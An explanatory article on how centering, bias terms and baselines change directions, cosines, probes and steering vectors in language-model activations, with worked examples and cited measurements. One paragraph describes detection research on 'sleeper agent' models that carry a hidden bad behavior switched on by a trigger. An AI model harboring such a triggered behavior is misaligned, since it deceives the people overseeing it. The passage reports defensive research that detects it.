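# How centering, bias terms and baselines affect directions in activation space

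## Points, directions and readouts in activation space

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate numbers to work out what the network represents and how it arrives at its answers. They often describe what the network represents as directions. For example, one direction might separate French text from English text, and another might separate refusing a request from complying with it. How far a list of numbers lies along a direction depends on the starting point of the measurement. The default starting point is the list of all zeros, which may not be a neutral state of the network. Researchers can measure from a different point by subtracting an average from the data (centering), adding a constant to a formula (a bias term), or comparing a value with a chosen reference value (a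 baseline). These choices can change which direction a researcher finds and what it seems to mean.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of graph paper, three specify a point in a room, and the thousands in a large language model's activation specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the arithmetic is the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a vector that specifies a point in the layer's space, and the point's position along a direction as reflecting how salient some feature of the input is. That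 position is always measured relative to a reference point.

The activations that researchers study most often come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. In the classic design, the MLP adds a fixed vector as its last step, so part of that sum is the same for every token of every text. This is one way a set of activations can end up centered away from zero.

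### Dot products, cosines and constants

To take the dot product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add the results, so (4, 3) · (2, −1) = 4×2 + 3×(−1) = 5. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (4, 3) has length √(16 + 9) = 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the two vectors, drawn as arrows, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Both arrows start at zero, which is easy to forget because the formula has no symbol for the starting point.

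In school algebra, y = 2x + 3 is a linear function because its graph is a straight line. In the stricter sense, a linear function has no constant term, so it is zero when x is zero and doubles when x doubles. The function y = 2x is linear in this sense, while y = 2x + 3 is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. For vectors, w · h is a linear function of the activation h, and w · h + c is an affine one. The constant c is called the bias term or intercept.

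The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known precursor dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in a language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same step represented gender in both pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term. They count two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The early evidence was less consistent than the king and queen example suggests. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions of that kind but scored below 30% on a larger benchmark. Researchers still disagree about what the hypothesis claims, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation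 Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish at least three readings.

Much of the practical work uses steering vectors and linear probes. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. The common method for computing one, difference in means, takes the average activation over examples that show the behavior and subtracts the average over examples that don't. Adding the resulting vector v changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from an activation. It computes a score w · h + c and predicts that the property is present if the score is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the bias term c. Some researchers leave out the bias term. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) defines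 the probe score as w · h.

### Three different things in the same format

An activation, a steering vector and the weights of a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, but a computer stores each as an array of, say, 4,096 numbers, and code can add any one to another. Most of the confusion about reference points comes from mixing them up.

An activation is a point, and the numbers that describe it depend on where zero is. In the same way, a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is also about 293 kelvins, because the two scales have different zeros.

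A displacement is the difference between two activations. Moving the origin doesn't change it, just as a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is also a rise of ten kelvins. A difference in means is a displacement because each mean is a point. Strictly, a direction is a displacement without its length, but researchers often blur the distinction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the example of a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. That study added a difference in means to activations at its full length, which affects the result. It also scaled the same vector to length one and removed that direction from activations, an operation that doesn't depend on the original length. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues object only that the study reported them as evidence for a single object.

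A readout is a rule that turns an activation into a score, and the weights of a probe are the rule's coefficients. When coordinates change, displacements behave like quantities on a shopping list and readouts behave like prices per unit. The bill is the sum of each quantity times its price. If the units change from kilograms to grams, every quantity becomes a thousand times larger and every price a thousand times smaller, so the bill stays the same. Yao and colleagues state that under any invertible linear change of coordinates A, a displacement v becomes Av, while a readout w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to keep the scores the same.

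Adding a probe's weights to an activation, as people do when they use a probe as a steering vector, treats a readout as a displacement. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) calls this practice naive and holds that it is valid only when the geometry of the space is Euclidean, meaning that ordinary lengths and angles are the right ones to use. That seems mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that the practice fails. Once a researcher chooses a geometry, there is a definite way to convert readouts into displacements and back.

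A displacement can work very well as a readout. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behavior that a trigger switches on. The experimenters took the difference in mean activation between prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question about doing something dangerous and prompts in which it answers no. The dot product of this difference with new activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

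### What survives a change of reference point

Suppose a toy network has activations with only two entries, and two of these activations are a = (4, 3) and b = (3, 4). Measuring them from the reference point m = (3, 3) instead of from zero means subtracting m from each. This changes their coordinates but not the network or the points themselves. The example also uses a readout with weights w = (2, −1), first without a bias term and then with a bias term of −4.

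| Quantity | Measured from (0, 0) | Measured from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation a | (4, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Activation b | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Difference b − a | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of a and b | 0.96 | 0 |
| Scores of a and b, no bias term | 5 and 2 | 2 and −1 |
| Scores of a and b, bias term −4 | 1 and −2 | −2 and −5 |
| Scores of a and b, bias term reset to −1 | – | 1 and −2 |

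The difference survives because m cancels: (b − m) − (a − m) = b − a. Its length survives as well.

The cosine between two activations changes when the reference point moves. Measured from zero, (4, 3) and (3, 4) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.96. Measured from (3, 3), they are at right angles. From their midpoint (3.5, 3.5), they become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. From (−3, −3), the cosine is 0.99. The choice of reference point can therefore make the same two activations look similar, unrelated or opposed. Moving the reference point to m changes the dot product from a · b to a · b − m · (a + b) + m · m, and the two extra terms generally don't cancel. The lengths change too, from 5 to 1 when the reference point moves from zero to (3, 3).

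Measuring activations relative to the dataset's average partly solves this problem. Shifting every activation by some vector shifts the average by the same vector, so subtracting the average gives the same centered activations as before. Yao and colleagues note that a cosine taken after centering can therefore stay the same under shifts that would change the cosine of the raw activations. The result now depends on the dataset instead of the zero vector, which is an improvement only if the dataset is a sensible one. Cosines also depend on the choice of inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles), and Park and colleagues argue that a language model's training does not determine which one is right.

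Without a bias term, the move lowers every score by w · m = 3. If a positive score means that the concept is present, then b has the concept before the move but not after it. No new weights can restore the original scores for every activation. The weights (5, 2) restore the scores of 5 and 2 for these two activations, but an activation at m originally scored 3. Measured from m, it is the zero vector, so any readout without a bias term gives it a score of 0.

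If m is subtracted from every activation, adding w · m to the bias keeps every score the same without changing the weights. In the example, the new bias is −4 + 3 = −1. If the bias were left at −4, every score would fall by 3, and the answer for a would wrongly change from yes to no.

The gap between two scores is the same with or without the constant. The score of a exceeds the score of b by 3 in every row, because the gap is the readout applied to a displacement. The ranking of examples therefore stays the same, and so does any measure that depends only on rankings, such as AUROC. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* evaluates its probes by AUROC, so dropping the bias term doesn't change those results. The constant matters when a threshold is needed to classify examples as yes or no.

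### Which methods depend on the choice

A weighted sum of activations is a displacement if its coefficients sum to zero, as in a difference in means, and a point if they sum to one, as in an average. A displacement doesn't depend on the choice of origin, so steering with a difference in means v moves an activation h to the same place, h + αv, wherever the origin is. The average activation of a single class does depend on the origin, because its coordinates include the offset from zero to the region where activations normally lie. Steering with it therefore requires choosing a baseline to subtract first.

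Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a bias vector plus a few learned directions with non-negative weights. Yao and colleagues show that, in theory, adjusting the biases can absorb a shift of all activations and leave these weights unchanged. Chris Olah makes the same point in passing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he describes a feature as weakening by shrinking toward zero and remarks that a bias can shift this zero point for all features. Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of an activation contributes to an output. The gradient is a list of slopes, so it is a readout and the shift doesn't change it, but multiplying it by the raw activation makes zero the baseline again.

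The choice of reference point matters most for methods that remove something from an activation. One example is deleting the first coordinate of a = (4, 3) by setting it to zero. Measured from the origin, the result is (0, 3). Measured from (3, 3), the activation is (1, 0), and deleting its first coordinate gives (0, 0), which is (3, 3) in the original coordinates. The reference point now affects the network's computation as well as the description of the activation, because the rest of the network receives (0, 3) in one case and (3, 3) in the other. Replacing a component's whole output with zero, a common form of ablation, raises the same problem, as does projecting a direction out of an activation.

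## How far activations lie from zero, and what that does to cosine similarity

In most language models, the average activation is a long vector, and every activation contains something close to it. It therefore matters whether a researcher measures activations from zero or from their average. This shared offset makes activations from unrelated texts point in similar directions from zero, which gives them high cosine similarity. Researchers call such a set of vectors anisotropic, meaning that it favors some directions over others.

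### Two measures of the offset

The older measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so without an offset the average should be near 0. The other measure compares the length of the average activation with the average length:

r = ‖mean of h‖ / mean of ‖h‖

It is 0 if the activations cancel out and 1 if they all point the same way.

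When all activations have the same length, the average cosine is r², because the average dot product over all pairs equals the dot product of the mean with itself. For example, (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, and their mean (3.5, 3.5) has length 4.95, so r is 0.99 and r² is 0.98. The four possible pairs, counting each vector with itself, have cosines of 1, 1, 0.96 and 0.96, which also average 0.98. With thousands of vectors, these self-pairs barely affect the average. The squaring matters when comparing studies, since an r of 0.5 sounds large but corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.25.

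### Measurements in recent models

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the offset at each layer of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they averaged the token's activations over a large sample of web text to get its centroid. They then computed how far the center of these centroids lies from zero and how far a typical centroid lies from that center.

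| Model and layer | Distance of center from zero | Average distance of a centroid from center | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, layer 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
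| Gemma-2, layer 26 (last) | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

The large increase in distance from zero is partly because activations get longer as layers add to the residual stream. The ratio of the centroids' spread to their distance from zero is more informative. It falls with depth in both models, so the centroids move away from zero faster than they spread out.

By Pythagoras, a ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a random-pair cosine of roughly 1/(1 + 0.81²), or 0.60. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found a similar value for GPT-2 by the older measure, about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. The agreement is partly luck, because centroids average away what context contributes, so individual activations spread more widely than centroids do.

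Some models are less off-center. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports an r between 0.33 and 0.44 from layer 2 to layer 28 of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. That would put the average cosine at about 0.11 to 0.19. Tuomi left out the first 16 tokens of each document, where models often produce extreme activations.

The offset also depends on the text. Tuomi compared average directions in Phi-2 across datasets and found cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 between two samples of prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 between prose and code. The cosine between prose and a prompt that repeats a single token was close to zero. A model's "mean offset" therefore means its mean offset on some kind of text.

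The offset is also spread unevenly over the coordinates. Adler and colleagues found that 10 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 25 of Gemma-2's 2,304 have values roughly 10 to 100 times the median. These values barely change with the input, so they add nearly the same large amount to every dot product.

### What centering does to the cosines

Subtracting the mean from activations can bring their cosine similarity close to zero. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The average cosine similarity between pairs of cluster centers was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after. In the image model DinoV2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. Brzozowski and Chung compare uncentered activations to the stars in a distant galaxy, which lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far from each other.

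Brzozowski and Chung were checking a claim about archetypal sparse autoencoders, which build each direction as a weighted average of cluster centers. Their developers had reported that separate training runs ended with very similar directions, as measured by cosine. A weighted average of points in a cloud far from zero stays in that cloud, so the offset alone makes the directions from two runs look similar. The more serious problem was that the runs had started from identical directions. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random starts, the archetypal runs ended further apart than runs of ordinary sparse autoencoders. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 for the archetypal runs and 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

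The offset can also hide a separation between groups of activations. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same medium and 0.65 if one came from an image and the other from text. When Zeng and colleagues rescaled the activations to unit length and subtracted the overall mean, they found that images and text occupied separate regions. The average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences.

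The displacement from sad to happy was nevertheless similar in images and text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.47, whereas random directions would give between −0.03 and 0.03. This comparison needed no centering because each vector is already a difference.

The practice of centering is older than transformers' current popularity. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, worked with word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. Their recipe has three steps:

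1. Subtract the average word vector from every word vector.
2. Find the few directions along which the centered vectors vary most (the top principal components).
3. Remove each vector's component along those directions.

The processed vectors did better on tests of word similarity, analogy and text classification, across several languages. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives a reason for removing the top components, which is that they partly encode how common a word is, and this has little to do with its meaning. Subtracting the average only moves the reference point, but removing components changes the differences between words, so it can delete information that someone else might need.

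Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the word vectors inside language models point almost evenly in all directions around their own center, according to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026). The narrow cone that researchers had first described was mostly a common shift of the vectors away from zero.

### Why zero still matters to the network

It would be tempting to conclude that zero is an arbitrary point and that centered cosines are the true ones. The network's own arithmetic treats zero as special, however. Before an attention module or MLP reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it, and the rescaling is about zero. The simpler version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates:

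RMSNorm(h) = h / √(average of the squared coordinates of h)

The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which the examples here leave out. Doubling h also doubles the denominator, so all points on a ray from zero give the same output. The output therefore depends only on the activation's direction from zero, which is what an uncentered cosine compares.

LayerNorm, the older version, first subtracts an average, which people sometimes confuse with mean-centering. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of a single activation, while mean-centering averages each coordinate over many activations. For the activation (4, 3), the average over coordinates is 3.5, and subtracting it gives (0.5, −0.5). If the dataset's mean is (3, 3), mean-centering gives (1, 0).

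LayerNorm's subtraction removes only the component along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). The coordinates of a mean offset of (6, −6, 0) average zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. In practice the subtraction removes very little. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that activations lie almost at right angles to that direction, even in models trained with RMSNorm, which omit this subtraction. Nearly all of the mean offset must then lie in other directions, which the subtraction doesn't affect.

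Normalization discards length, so a network without an offset could lose information about how strongly a feature is present. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents a feature and the activation contains no other features. The table shows the result of RMSNorm for three feature strengths, without an offset and with an offset of (0, 5).

| Strength | Activation without offset | After RMSNorm | Activation with offset | After RMSNorm |
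|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (0.5, 5) | (0.14, 1.41) |
| 5 | (5, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (5, 5) | (1, 1) |
| 50 | (50, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (50, 5) | (1.41, 0.14) |

Without the offset, the next module receives the same vector in all three cases. Adding the offset keeps strengths of 0.5 and 5 distinct, with outputs of 0.14 and 1, because the feature's strength is then measured relative to the offset. This works best for strengths fairly close to the offset's size. At much larger strengths, the output levels off near 1.41.

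### Where the offset comes from

One conjecture is that networks have a mean offset because it keeps feature strengths distinguishable after normalization. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that this is why the offset exists. The second coordinate in the example could also come from another active feature, and a real activation contains many features at once. A constant offset would be a more stable reference than a changing mix of features, but its usefulness isn't evidence that training produces it for this purpose.

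Tuomi proposes a different function and tests it experimentally. Each hidden unit of an MLP computes w · x + b, where x is the normalized activation, and passes on very little when the result is negative. If m is the average of x, the average result is w · m + b, so w · m acts as a second bias term. In Phi-2, this second bias is typically 48 to 56 times as large as b. It is mostly negative, which keeps most units switched off most of the time.

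To test whether Phi-2 depends on this offset, Tuomi removed each activation's component along the mean direction, one layer at a time. At layer 10, the share of hidden units with an output above 0.5 rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Removing the component also changed the model's next-token predictions 11 to 71 times as much, depending on the layer, as removing the same amount along a random direction. Tuomi measured this change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Adding the removed component back along a random direction didn't help, but adding it back along the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with that of layer 10, restored almost normal behavior. Zero is therefore an abnormal value along the mean direction for Phi-2, not a neutral one.

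An edited activation might disturb a network simply because it is unlike the network's usual activations. Tuomi partly addresses this by using an ordinary prompt that repeats one token over and over. This makes the denominator in LayerNorm 8 to 15 times larger, which shrinks the offset without any editing. At layer 24, units were on 79% of the time on average, up from 9%.

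## Which average to subtract when building a steering vector

A simple way to build a steering vector is to run a model on texts that show the desired behavior and average the activations. For example, the average over a few hundred loving messages might serve as a "loving" vector. But because of the mean offset, this average points mostly toward the region where all the model's activations lie. Researchers therefore subtract a second average, which can come from ordinary web text, neutral words, similar texts or texts that show the opposite behavior. Each of these removes most or all of the offset, but they differ in what else they remove and what they add.

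### What a class average contains

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation from a set of texts that share a behavior as a sum of three parts:

x = αf + b + v

Here f is the direction that represents the behavior, and α is its strength in this activation. The vector b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and v is the rest of the activation, which depends on the text. If v varies independently from text to text and averages to zero, the average activation over many texts approaches ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average strength. Jorgensen and colleagues estimate b by averaging activations over a sample of training text. Subtracting this estimate from the first average leaves roughly ᾱf, which they use as the steering vector.

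Suppose the offset is (10, 0, 0), a love feature is (0, 1, 0) and a hate feature is (0, 0, 1). The average activation is (10, 1, 0) for loving texts and (10, 0, 1) for hateful ones. Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. The two averages point in almost the same direction, even though the features are at right angles. Subtracting (10, 0, 0) from each average recovers the features exactly.

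The offset also weakens the raw average as a steering vector. Adding the raw average at strength 3 to an activation at (10, 0, 0) gives (40, 3, 0), while adding the centered vector at the same strength gives (10, 3, 0). The next module normalizes the activation, so the effect depends on the size of the love coordinate relative to the rest. The love coordinate is 0.075 of the offset coordinate with the raw average and 0.3 with the centered vector. More strength barely helps the raw average, because the ratio stays below 0.1, its value in the raw average itself. More strength also shrinks every other feature in the activation relative to the offset, which could plausibly make the model's text less coherent.

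The model's weak point is its assumption that v averages to zero. For one experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 loving paragraphs, each four lines long. The effects of that format and of GPT-3.5's style on the activations do not average out, so the vector includes them along with love.

### What each subtraction removes and adds

Extending the model to many features shows what any subtraction does. If an activation is the offset plus a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength, then

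target average − reference average = sum over features of (average strength in target texts − average strength in reference texts) × feature

The offset cancels no matter which reference texts are used. A feature cancels only if it is equally strong, on average, in both sets of texts. If it is stronger in the reference texts, it enters the vector with a minus sign. Real activations may not be such a simple sum, but the formula makes the options easy to compare.

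| Average subtracted | What cancels | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The offset, the target feature and anything else the target texts share |
| Broad training text | The offset | The target feature, plus the shared format and style of the target texts |
| A related category (sports stories minus all stories) | The offset and the "story" feature | The sports feature, minus a little of every other genre |
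| An opposite concept (love minus hate) | The offset and whatever loving and hateful texts share, such as strong emotion | More love and less hate |

In the toy example, suppose one training text in ten is loving and one in ten is hateful. The broad average is (10, 0.1, 0.1), and subtracting it from the loving average gives (0, 0.9, −0.1). The result has a cosine of 0.99 with the love feature, compared with 0.10 for the raw loving average. The last entry is slightly negative because loving texts contain less hate than ordinary text.

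The reference has to be broad for this to work. If the reference texts are half loving and half hateful, their average is (10, 0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the two class averages. Love and hate then have a cosine of −1, as any two points do when measured from their midpoint. The subtraction alone produces this result, but a researcher could easily conclude from it that the model represents love and hate as opposites. With k equally common classes and features at right angles, the cosine is −1/(k−1), so the effect shrinks as the number of classes grows.

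Subtracting the average of a related category removes features shared across that category, which subtracting a broad average can leave in. For example, sports stories contain both a sports feature and a story feature, and subtracting the average of web text removes neither. Subtracting the average of all stories removes the story feature, but it also subtracts some of each genre's feature. If sports, fantasy and science fiction are equally common, the result is two thirds of the sports feature minus one third of each of the other two. If the features are equally strong and at right angles, this result has a cosine of 0.82 with the sports feature, compared with 0.71 for sports plus story. With ten equally common genres, the 0.82 would rise to 0.95.

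Subtracting an opposite concept is called counterbalanced subtraction. It comes from activation addition, a 2023 method by Turner and colleagues, who subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from its activations for "Love". In the toy example, the result is (0, 1, −1), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the love feature. Adding it at strength 3 to an activation at (10, 0, 0) gives (10, 3, −3). The original activation contained no hate, so its hate component is now −3, a value that ordinary text might never produce. This problem doesn't arise if love and hate are two ends of a single direction. Hate is then (0, −1, 0), and the difference is twice the love feature.

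In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the opposite concept in a sentiment experiment. They steered Gemma-2-2B with the average for positive sentences minus the average for negative ones. By their measure, this strengthened the intended sentiment on 64% of positive prompts but only 16% of negative ones. The reversed vector did so on 21% of positive prompts and 72% of negative ones. A single direction would also produce this pattern, so we can't tell from it whether positive and negative sentiment are separate features. The vector is a poor choice for anyone who wants more emotional text of either kind, but it may suit someone who wants a kinder chatbot and would welcome less hate.

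### The first experiments with mean-centering

Jorgensen and colleagues tested mean-centering in 2023 on models that were already fairly old. Their clearest demonstration used GPT-2 XL and 200 short stories written by GPT-3.5 in each of three genres. They averaged the layer 29 activations for each genre and applied the logit lens to each average. The logit lens takes the dot product of a vector with every token's output vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

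Without centering, the top five words were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After subtracting the average over 200 web texts, the top words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports. At another layer, however, the centered sports vector gave "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which suggest dramatic fiction in general as much as sport. The formula predicts that some general story content will remain, because average web text contains few stories.

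The second experiment tested ways to steer GPT-2 Small away from toxic text. The model continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments, and two classifiers scored the continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The centered average of loving texts did better on both measures than the same average without centering, the love-minus-hate vector and no steering. A centered average of non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more positive.

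These scores are weak evidence of quality because neither classifier measured fluency, and a model can avoid insults while rambling about love. Many of the published samples are barely coherent, and one ends a sentence with "forever, forever, forever". Jorgensen and colleagues also steered stories from one genre to another, which made words from the target genre more frequent. They compared these stories only with unsteered text, so the experiment shows that centered vectors work but not whether centering is the reason.

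The third experiment gives the best evidence because its answers can be marked right or wrong. It uses function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. A simple way to build one is to average activations over prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Researchers then add this average to the model's activations while it processes a prompt with no examples. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, steering at layer 15 gave an average accuracy of 45.7% over six tasks with centering and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

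In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the comparison on GPT-J. They chose the best layer and steering strength separately for each method and task.

| Task | Accuracy without centering | Accuracy with centering |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
| Capitalizing a word | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
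| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% |

Centering improved steering vectors on every task and doubled their accuracy for capitals. It mattered much less for conceptors, which multiply an activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector to it. Their accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.3% on capitals and fell slightly on capitalizing words. This is probably because an uncentered conceptor keeps the offset as one of its directions, whereas an uncentered steering vector adds a second copy of it.

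In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues found that centering did not improve accuracy at every layer of GPT-J. They expected it to help most where activations were most anisotropic, but their measurements of average cosine similarity did not predict where it helped. Neither finding fits the idea that the offset is the whole problem. If it were, a larger offset should have meant a larger gain. One possible explanation is that average cosine similarity compares the offset with all the variation in the activations, while a steering vector gets worse when the offset is large relative to one particular feature. Jorgensen and colleagues did not test this.

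### Neutral words as the reference

Researchers now often subtract a reference average. A common method for single concepts appears in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models can report concepts that a researcher has inserted into their activations. The researcher prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word and records the activation just before the answer begins. The concept vector is this activation minus the average activation when other words replace that word in the prompt.

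Several studies instead subtract the average activation for a fixed list of neutral words. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used 152 words in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used 99. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) gives the same reason for the subtraction as Jorgensen and colleagues.

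For building a steering vector, neutral words in the same prompt are probably a better reference than web text. Tuomi's comparison of prose and code in Phi-2 showed that the offset depends on the kind of text. An activation at the end of a chat prompt contains features for the chat format and for the start of an answer, and activations on web text would contain little of either. Subtracting the average over neutral words in the same prompt cancels these features. The vector still depends on which neutral words are used. If they are concrete nouns, the vector for "justice" should contain something like "abstract word" as well as justice.

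*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared such vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, after subtracting the average for 100 common nouns. The mean cosine between two concept vectors was 0.032, so little shared offset remained. The standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times that of random directions in a space of the same size, so many pairs of concepts were clearly similar or clearly opposed.

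For behaviors that no single word captures, researchers compare sets of texts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) subtracts the average over 243 neutral completions from the average over 243 completions that express a concept. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a shortcut for cases without matched counterexamples, which is to subtract the average of the full dataset, target examples included. Including them sounds like a mistake, but it changes only the length of the vector. If a share p of the dataset shows the behavior, with average T, and the rest has average R, then

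T − (pT + (1 − p)R) = (1 − p)(T − R)

Subtracting the average of the whole dataset from the target average gives a vector in the same direction as subtracting the average of only the non-target examples. If half the dataset shows the behavior, the vector is half as long, and doubling the steering strength compensates for this.

### Tests on newer models

Few studies directly compare centered and uncentered vectors on newer models. Two studies from 2026 include a version with nothing subtracted, but both used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

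In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing a request. They counted an answer as a success if another model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. The uncentered vector was the average activation over prompts that set up the target behavior. For a second version, they subtracted the average over negative examples.

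The third version used a baseline that matched the prompt more closely. Each prompt first tells or shows the model what to do, such as to talk about dogs, and ends with an unrelated question and the opening words of an answer. Ye and colleagues ran this ending by itself and subtracted the resulting activation, a method they call tail subtraction.

| Model | Nothing subtracted | Negative examples subtracted | Same ending subtracted | Cosine between full prompt and ending alone |
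|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% | 0.82 |

Each success rate is the best over many layers and steering strengths, so it measures potential more than typical performance. The ordering is the same in all three models, and it also held for directions from principal components. The gap between the second and third columns of success rates matters as much as the gap between the first and second. The references in the second and third columns both cancel a shared offset, so the further improvement must come from the other things that the more closely matched reference removes.

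Ye and colleagues write that tail subtraction helped more in Gemma and Qwen, where the full prompt and its ending had the most in common. Their success rates don't support this for Qwen, which gained 32 points over the uncentered vector, while Llama gained 38 despite having the lowest cosine similarity. As in the 2023 experiments, the size of the shared part did not predict how much removing it helped.

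Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a different benefit of centering: it made degenerate text less common. They averaged activations over sentences about a concept, such as sentiment or politics, and steered two Gemma-2 models with either this raw average or a centered vector, made by subtracting the average for random sentences. The raw average produced degenerate text, mostly long and repetitive, in 58% of the settings they tried, compared with 30% for the centered vector. On 500 new prompts per concept, however, the two vectors were about equally good at strengthening the concept, with success rates that never differed by more than 5 percentage points and were sometimes higher for the raw average.

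The vectors' different lengths may explain part of the difference in degenerate text. Both vectors were scaled by the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 5, but a raw average is usually much longer because it includes the offset. In the toy example, a multiplier of 5 moves an activation by about 50 units with the raw average and by 5 with the centered vector. A fairer test would scale both vectors to the same length first.

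*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* scales its vectors so that a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. This makes strengths comparable across layers and models, but an activation's length is its distance from zero, so it depends partly on the offset. If all activations have length 100 and their average has length 80, then by Pythagoras a typical activation is only 60 from the average. A strength of 1 moves it by 100, which is much further than activations usually vary.

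### Differences that centering leaves in

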